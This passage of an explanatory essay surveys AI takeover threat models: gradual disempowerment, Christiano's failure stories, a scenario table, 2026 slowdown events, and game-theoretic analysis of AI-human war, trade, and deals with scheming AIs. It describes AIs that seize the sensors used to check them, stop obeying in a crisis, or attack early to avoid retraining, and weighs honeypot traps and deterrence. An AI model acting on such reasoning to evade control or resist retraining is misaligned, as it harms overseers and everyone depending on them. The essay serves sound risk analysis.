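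Rentier states suggest that this outcome is likely in some countries and avoidable in others. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and has remained one. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, but when protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the king promised roughly $130 billion of extra spending on his subjects. A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still fear its people, but it would have less to fear if machines did its policing.

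### How trouble spreads

The benefits in this example restored people's incomes by making them dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues expect other remedies to create similar problems. A government could protect people from manipulative AI by regulating what they read and watch, but this would give officials power over what people believe.

Companies can also use their profits to influence the institutions that are supposed to restrain them. The tobacco industry did this for decades, shaping laws and public attitudes. Companies that gained from replacing workers could do the same, then use the friendlier laws to replace more workers.

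*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could become irreversible. Institutions that find human judgement slow and expensive leave more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they need to challenge those decisions, so leaving even more to AI seems sensible. People end up with little real power, even though they can still vote.

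It is hard to say when such a loss becomes permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic way to get it back. By this standard, the people in the invented country are not permanently disempowered as long as they can win an election and the winners' orders are obeyed.

### Drift, breakdown and collapse

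Christiano described a similar slow decline six years earlier, in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI would be best at pursuing goals that people can measure. A police force that used AI to reduce reported crime might end up discouraging people from reporting it. People would notice and correct such problems for a while, but as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to make the corrections too.

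Christiano expects popular movements for reform but doubts they would be well directed. Educated people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, since nearly everyone would be getting richer. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

The second half of the essay describes a more violent failure. Some AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that was the best way to get it. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then make a few systems fail. As the failures spread, the influence-seeking systems would no longer have a reason to obey. Generals might give orders that were not carried out. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that many systems would turn against humans during the same crisis.

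Slow damage can also end in a sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control, and accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, after years of AI-generated propaganda, mass surveillance and unemployment. A cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, and distrustful governments drift into war instead of helping each other.

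This scenario differs from gradual disempowerment, in which the economy may be thriving when people lose control of it. It still involves attacks, since somebody has to break into the power grids. But nobody has to keep defeating humanity afterwards, because people are fighting one another.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why people could never rebuild. The RAND extinction study gives good reasons to think some people could rebuild.

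### Which takeover scenarios involve a fight?

By 2021, researchers had described at least seven scenarios in which AI systems end up making the most important decisions. The scenarios differ in how quickly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems come to have the wrong goals. The researchers didn't count contested steps, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

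| Scenario | What happens | Does AI have to win a fight? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden superintelligence (Bostrom and others) | One AI quickly surpasses people at everything and seizes control | Yes, soon after its release and with few resources |
| Flash economy (Andrew Critch) | Within months, a few AI systems run whole industries, and later use up resources people need | Perhaps, but its factories are well defended before people object |
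| *What failure looks like*, first half (Christiano) | AI pursues measurable goals and people slowly lose influence | No |
| Another alignment failure story (Christiano) | AI that learned to make things look good seizes the cameras and sensors people use to check on it | Yes, at the end, when it already runs much of the economy |
| Production Web (Critch) | Automated companies maximise output until people can't survive | Perhaps, late and from a strong position |
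| *What failure looks like*, second half (Christiano) | Influence-seeking systems stop obeying during a crisis | Yes, but the crisis has already weakened people |
| Soft takeoff (Kokotajlo) | One AI gradually outgrows its rivals, then defeats everyone | Yes, against people and other AI systems |

Only one of the seven clearly involves no fight, which gives the sceptic some support. But in most of the others the fight comes late, after people have given AI systems factories, money and authority, so the systems need less skill to win it than an AI that starts with nothing would.

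The slow scenarios have a different weakness, which is that people would have years to respond, often with smaller disasters to warn them, rather than no time at all as in a sudden takeover. A slow scenario therefore needs a reason why people don't use those years. The usual one is competition, since each company or country fears that its rivals will overtake it if it stops.

Some researchers take the scenario without a fight as seriously as the violent ones. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. The average estimates were 18% for the slow drift in the first half of Christiano's account, 16% for a sudden superintelligence and 16% for influence-seeking systems.

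### Would people let it happen?

People usually resist when machines take their livelihoods. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for describing only the feedback that makes matters worse and for treating people as onlookers. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

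Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist. They recommend that governments require human oversight of important decisions, limit what AI may own and tax its earnings. But they think such rules would mostly delay the loss of control. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. If only some countries adopt the rules, the countries where people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies.

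Jedlička's examples are mixed evidence. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of both revolts were often short-lived. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, winning limits on studios' use of AI after a five-month strike. They could win because the studios still needed them. A strike by people whom AI had already replaced would not hurt their former employers, which is why Kulveit and colleagues worry about the loss of this dependence.

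Nuclear weapons and climate change are two precedents for how governments might respond. Since 1945 no country has used a nuclear weapon in war, partly because the damage would be immediate and the victim could retaliate. Countries have been less successful at limiting climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect of carbon dioxide in 1896 and largely agreed about the danger by the 1980s, but the world still burns enormous amounts of coal, oil and gas. Gradual disempowerment is more like climate change, because it would be slow and profitable, and no single decision would do much harm.

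### If everyone had a loyal AI

AI could help people notice what was happening and defend their interests. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, one reader expects people with reasonably well-aligned AI to use it to reverse harms such as manipulative social media. Another thinks they could use it to improve their own reasoning. Christiano is fairly hopeful too, and says there that in the median outcome people align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

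But loyal AI wouldn't remove the competition. Suppose 100 companies each have a perfectly loyal AI adviser. Replacing a company's staff with AI would earn its owner $10 million a year but do $20 million of damage to society, spread equally among the 100 owners. Each owner who automates gains $10 million and suffers only $200,000 of the resulting damage, so every adviser recommends it. Once all 100 owners have automated, each has gained $10 million and lost $20 million.

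The example illustrates why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI with its user isn't enough. But good AI advisers could warn all 100 owners about the result, draft an agreement to prevent it, and catch anyone who cheated. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, as well as better tools for bargaining. Loyal AI would make a solution much easier to find if the owners wanted one and the public had a say in it.

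### Would there be a fight at the end?

If people eventually realise that they have lost control and try to take it back, somebody or something would have to stop them for the loss of control to last. The sceptic could fairly call this a contested step.

Christiano accepts much of this. When a commenter complained that readers had come away thinking the essay's scenarios involved no robot armies, Christiano agreed that machines would take over by force fairly soon after the slow decline, but thought people would already have missed their chance by then. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano said that AI systems would by that stage be doing almost everything in the world. They wouldn't want people to reverse the changes and could clearly stop anyone who tried.

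Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and break it up before it put real pressure on officials. Protesters would then face their own country's police machines, perhaps with the approval of neighbours who liked the benefits they received. So even gradual disempowerment may depend on AI being able to win a fight. Unlike in an AI attack, people would have built and paid for the winning side themselves, over many years in which hardly anyone thought of it as an opponent.

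### Why would powerful people give up power?

Owners and officials are harder to fit into the theory. In the invented country, someone still receives about $2 trillion a year in after-tax profits, and someone still runs the government. An owner who replaces troublesome staff with obedient machines gains power. The theory may therefore explain how most people lose influence, but not why everyone does. A small group could end up ruling everyone else without a coup, much as it would after an AI-assisted one.

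Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would push powerful people aside too. A company whose directors insisted on checking every decision would be slower than one that let AI decide, and financial markets might move too fast for people to follow. Christiano imagines investors whose companies grow ever more profitable. When they try to use the money to change the world, their advisers trick them into thinking they have succeeded.

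Wealth also protects people less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Unlike in the AI case, though, that power went to other people.

People can delegate decisions and still keep power over whoever makes them. A king who leaves the government to his ministers can dismiss them, as long as he would notice if they betrayed him and the guards would obey him. If AI stays obedient, its owners can take their decisions back. If it deceives them to prevent this, it is a misaligned AI hiding from people who would stop it, and it again has to overcome human opposition. For every human to lose power without deception or force, owners would have to understand so little of their own affairs that they no longer knew what to take back.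 That could happen over several generations, but it is the least convincing part of the theory.

### What people did in 2026

The events of 2026 are an early test of whether people would resist. On July 28, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The Decoder notes that they wanted the ability to slow this research but did not call for a pause, and that they disagreed about much else.

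Few people are better placed to resist than those who build the technology. But the signatories said competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and held back some larger training runs until it had set stricter safety requirements. It restarted one of those runs on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced a pause in August only days after Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were good enough to continue.

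According to Axios, OpenAI found that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, and a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the model was also showing signs of misalignment. People noticed a danger and delayed valuable work because of it. But a model that might break into other companies' computers is an obvious danger, while gradual disempowerment would come mostly from models that passed their tests and did people's jobs well.

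People outside the companies resisted too. Axios notes that AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres had led the campaign for a slowdown before company leaders took it up. Other opponents had gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička considers such protests too small to halt the spread of AI, but thinks they could grow if people came to resent it for other reasons, such as surveillance.

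All this is real opposition, and it came well before most people had lost their jobs or influence. It produced delays and stricter safety requirements at OpenAI, but it didn't stop AI companies from building more capable models or their customers from giving those models more work.

### What competition does to a refusal

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen to a company that refuses alone. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. Nearly a thousand OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist the pressure.

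People might need to stop only one step of a takeover by force, but to prevent gradual disempowerment by refusing, they may have to succeed at every company and in every powerful country. If ten companies could each supply a dangerous system, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 11%, the same as the AI's chance of success in the ten-step plan.

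A law or treaty could turn those ten decisions into one. The July signatories hoped governments would make this possible, and some politicians wanted companies to start without waiting. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the leading developers to work together. They thought coordinated efforts to slow the most advanced AI were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

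Coordination among American companies would be easier to arrange than a treaty, but it would leave their foreign competitors free to continue. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. Chinese developers are closing the gap with models that anyone can download, so a government that later decided to restrict these models would have to find every copy.

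## Whether the risk of losing would deter an AI

An AI that expects to lose may decide not to fight, so people might prevent an attack without defeating the AI. The AI in the ten-step plan from the first section had about an 11% chance of success. If the risk of failure deterred nine out of ten such AIs from trying, the chance that a given one would take over would fall to about 1%.

Whether the risk of losing would deter an AI depends on what the AI believes and wants, as well as on who would win. The risk wouldn't deter an AI that underestimates human resistance or has nothing to lose.

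### The bargaining model of war

Wars destroy things that both sides value, so there should be some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Thirty years later, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied Fearon's model to a conflict between AI and humanity in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

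Suppose an AI and humans dispute a prize worth 100, such as the world's land, energy and computers. If they fight, the AI has a 0.6 probability of winning everything, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, the AI would get 50 from a war (0.6 × 100 − 10) and humans would get 30 (0.4 × 100 − 10). Both sides would therefore do better with any split that gives the AI between 50 and 70. More generally, if the AI wins with probability p, and fighting loses the AI c₁ and humans c₂ as shares of the prize, both sides do better with any split that gives the AI a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

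The model predicts peace on terms that people would dislike. If they owned the whole prize beforehand, they would have to give up at least half of it.

Fearon finds that rational opponents might still fight mainly because they have private information about their strength and a motive to lie about it, or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein thinks both problems would be especially bad between AI and people. He singles out three causes of war: misjudged strength, shifting power and a lack of focal points, meaning limits on fighting that each side expects the other to respect.

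### Misjudged strength

If the AI in the example thinks its chance of winning is 0.9, it will want at least 80. People who think its chance is 0.6 will offer no more than 70, so no deal is possible.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 began partly because the two sides disagreed about who would win. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Russia saw no need for real concessions, so Japan attacked. Japan knew much more about both armies, but it couldn't easily correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts and proof might have revealed how Japan planned to win. An AI could have the same difficulty. To prove that it could disable a power grid, it might have to show people the flaw it meant to use, which engineers would then repair.

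Goldstein expects such mistakes to be common because AI and humanity have never fought a war, and nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of victory. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He expects people in particular to be overconfident, since many doubt that AI could ever be a real opponent. People who were certain of winning would offer the AI in the example no more than 10, when it would accept no less than 50. Leaders could make this mistake if they took the adversarial bound to mean that they couldn't lose.

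### Shifting power

A deal can also fail when both sides agree about their strength. Suppose everyone knows that the AI's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will be 0.95 next year. The AI could then expect 85 from a war, so it would reject any deal that gave it less, and people would get at most 15. Fighting now is worth 30 to people, so they may strike first, for instance by destroying data centres.

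The AI would prefer to avoid this war, and it could promise to take only 60 next year. But nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger. Even giving people a large share in advance might not be enough. Suppose a tenth of the prize is available this year and the AI lets people have all of it. Next year it could expect 75.5 from fighting over the remaining 90 (0.95 × 90 − 10). That would leave people with at most 14.5 next year and 24.5 in total, which is still less than 30.

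Fearon points out that a side losing power may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept. An AI that expected people to attack for this reason would have a motive to attack first.

Goldstein thinks AI is likely to cause such shifts because its abilities could grow quickly and sometimes suddenly. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous, since two sides can adjust a deal to gradual change. He suggests capping the growth of AI's abilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI.

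Some deals would themselves shift power. If an AI agreed to let people install an off switch, it would be weaker in every later negotiation. The Winter War began in 1939 after Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more.

The advantage of attacking first creates a similar problem. Suppose the AI would win 75% of the time if it attacked first, but only 45% of the time if people did. Attacking first is then worth 65 to the AI and 45 to people, which adds up to 110, so no division of 100 would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this advantage has often caused wars on its own, because states have lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it is more likely to make other problems worse by reducing the range of deals both sides would accept.

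### Threats against an opponent without cities

Once a war has started, each side may hold back because it expects the other to do the same. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the best choice only for a side that trusts its enemy to do the same.

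Enemies can coordinate on a focal point, economist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that stands out to everyone. In war this might be a coastline, or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such limits usually protect something on both sides. In 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the United States should target an enemy's forces, not its civilians, which would give the enemy a strong reason to spare American cities.

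If an AI had no cities or civilians, people could not offer to spare them in return for the AI sparing theirs. Any copy of the AI might take part in the fighting, biological weapons wouldn't harm it, and bombing its data centres could kill people too. People would therefore have few ways to retaliate in kind, and few of the attacks they could threaten would hurt the AI more than themselves.

Fearon's paper gives a reason to think this problem may be solvable. He thinks that two states whose only problem was coordination could easily solve it by talking, and an AI could talk too. Goldstein suggests publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers, so that both sides know what they would lose by attacking. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. The territory would give them something to lose, but it could also become the kind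 of protected base that Karnofsky worries about.

Goldstein applies the model only to AI with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100, and its losses from fighting would be only 1, it would want at least 98. A deal would still be possible, but people would get at most 2. Two percent of a galaxy might be plenty, but if people had only 2% of the world's farmland, most would starve.

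### Trade instead of conflict

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, is closely associated with the view that misaligned AIs would usually have little reason to fight. Replying to Dung in 2024, Barnett noted that many social scientists consider war costlier and riskier than trade between rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate. An AI that wanted computers could earn money and buy them. An AI far more capable than people could legally grow much richer than them. People would also pose little threat to it, so it would gain little by attacking them.

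In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving legal freedoms to AIs that can plan and act independently. If the law stopped developers from modifying a misaligned AI or shutting it down, the AI would have less reason to hide its goals and could negotiate openly with people who disagreed.

Goldstein agrees in part. He wants AIs to be able to own property and make contracts, because trading partners have more to lose from a war. But trade doesn't solve the problem of shifting power. An AI with legal rights could spend years growing stronger, and people might then face the same war with worse odds. Even if peace lasted, people could gradually lose their influence.

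An AI might also fail to get rich. If companies could cheaply train or copy other AIs to do the same work, competition would push down its wages, and honest work might bring it very little compared with what it could gain by taking over.

If AI made human labour almost worthless, people would have to live off their property, and would need AIs to respect it. Those who expect peaceful trade argue that AIs would want secure property rights for themselves, especially since newer models would soon overtake them too. But a group can protect its own members' property while taking everyone else's. American settlers, for example, enforced contracts with each other while their government broke treaties with Native nations.

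The case for trade is therefore most convincing when AIs can earn a good living but cannot be confident of winning a war. It also assumes they expect to be around to spend what they earn.

### Attacks at poor odds

The risk of defeat deters an AI only if defeat is worse than what it can expect from peace. *Can the AI afford to wait?* considers a misaligned AI whose developers may retrain it or abandon it for a newer model. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that its developers will have changed its goals by then. Waiting gives it a 6% chance, so it does better to attack now. If the chance that its goals will be changed were 50%, waiting would give it a 30% chance, and it would wait.

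An AI in this position might accept very little in return for peace. Suppose it has a 5% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and a war would do it only 1 in damage because it is about to lose everything anyway. Attacking is then worth 4 to it. People can expect 85 from the same war (a 95% chance of winning the 100, minus 10 in damage), so they should be willing to give up as much as 15 to avoid it. But they may not know that the AI is misaligned, and it can't ask for a deal without telling them. Once they knew, they could retrain it and give up nothing.

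The AI might have less reason to panic than this suggests, because training might leave its goals mostly intact, or its successor might want similar things. One commenter on the post doubts that AIs will have such fixed goals. Another lists options less risky than a takeover, such as trading, asking for legal rights, or writing arguments for the AI's values that people might still read after it is deleted.

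These are good reasons not to treat a desperate attack as the default. But a third commenter points out that the first AIs able to attempt a takeover may not be very rational about when to act. Some might attack early even if waiting would be better for them, and a threat that deters most AIs would not stop them.

People would probably defeat an AI that attacked with only a 5% chance of ruling the world, but the AI might have a much better chance of killing ten million people, which is Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe.

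### What deterrence requires

Defences can deter an AI only if it knows about them, but it could use the details to get around them. Developers can partly avoid this problem by announcing that some apparent security gaps are traps without revealing which ones. Suppose an AI would succeed 60% of the time if it tried to escape through a real gap. If nine out of ten apparent gaps are traps and it can't tell the difference, its chance falls to 6%. This works less well if the AI learns to recognise the traps.

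To be deterred, an AI also has to believe that people will treat it better if it cooperates. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering deals to misaligned AIs that have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect more capable models to replace it, and they may not share its goals. If the AI revealed its misalignment or stopped sabotaging safety research, its developer would give money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests. The foundation would hold most of the money until people could check that the AI had kept the deal.

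The AI would have reasons to doubt the offer. It couldn't sue over a broken contract, and developers sometimes train models on invented facts. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that a company's staff have no authority to promise away resources that belong to everyone, now or in the future. People couldn't immediately verify the AI's promise not to attack later. The post therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon, such as payment for evidence of misalignment.

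Finally, the AI has to care about what it could lose. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible, and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would refuse any offer of less than half of it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. In its main example, an AI with w dollars has a utility, or level of satisfaction, of:

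u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This can never exceed 1 and is already 0.98 at $394, so owning the universe would be only slightly better than having $394. If the AI saw a 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance of people paying as promised, an offer of about $394 would be enough. Spread over time, that is about ten cents a day.

Forethought is cautiously optimistic that developers could train AIs to be risk-averse, because many degrees of risk aversion would work and the trait is easy to reward accurately. But developers would have to teach it through low-stakes choices and hope that it held when the AI had a real chance to take over. Even if it did, an AI that was nearly certain to win would attack, because it would consider victory more likely than payment.

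Strong defences let people offer the AI less in these deals. In the earlier examples, the AI with a 60% chance of winning wouldn't accept less than 50, while the desperate one with a 5% chance would settle for anything above 4. A small promise is also easier to believe than an enormous one. So people would do best to offer such deals while they would still probably win a fight.
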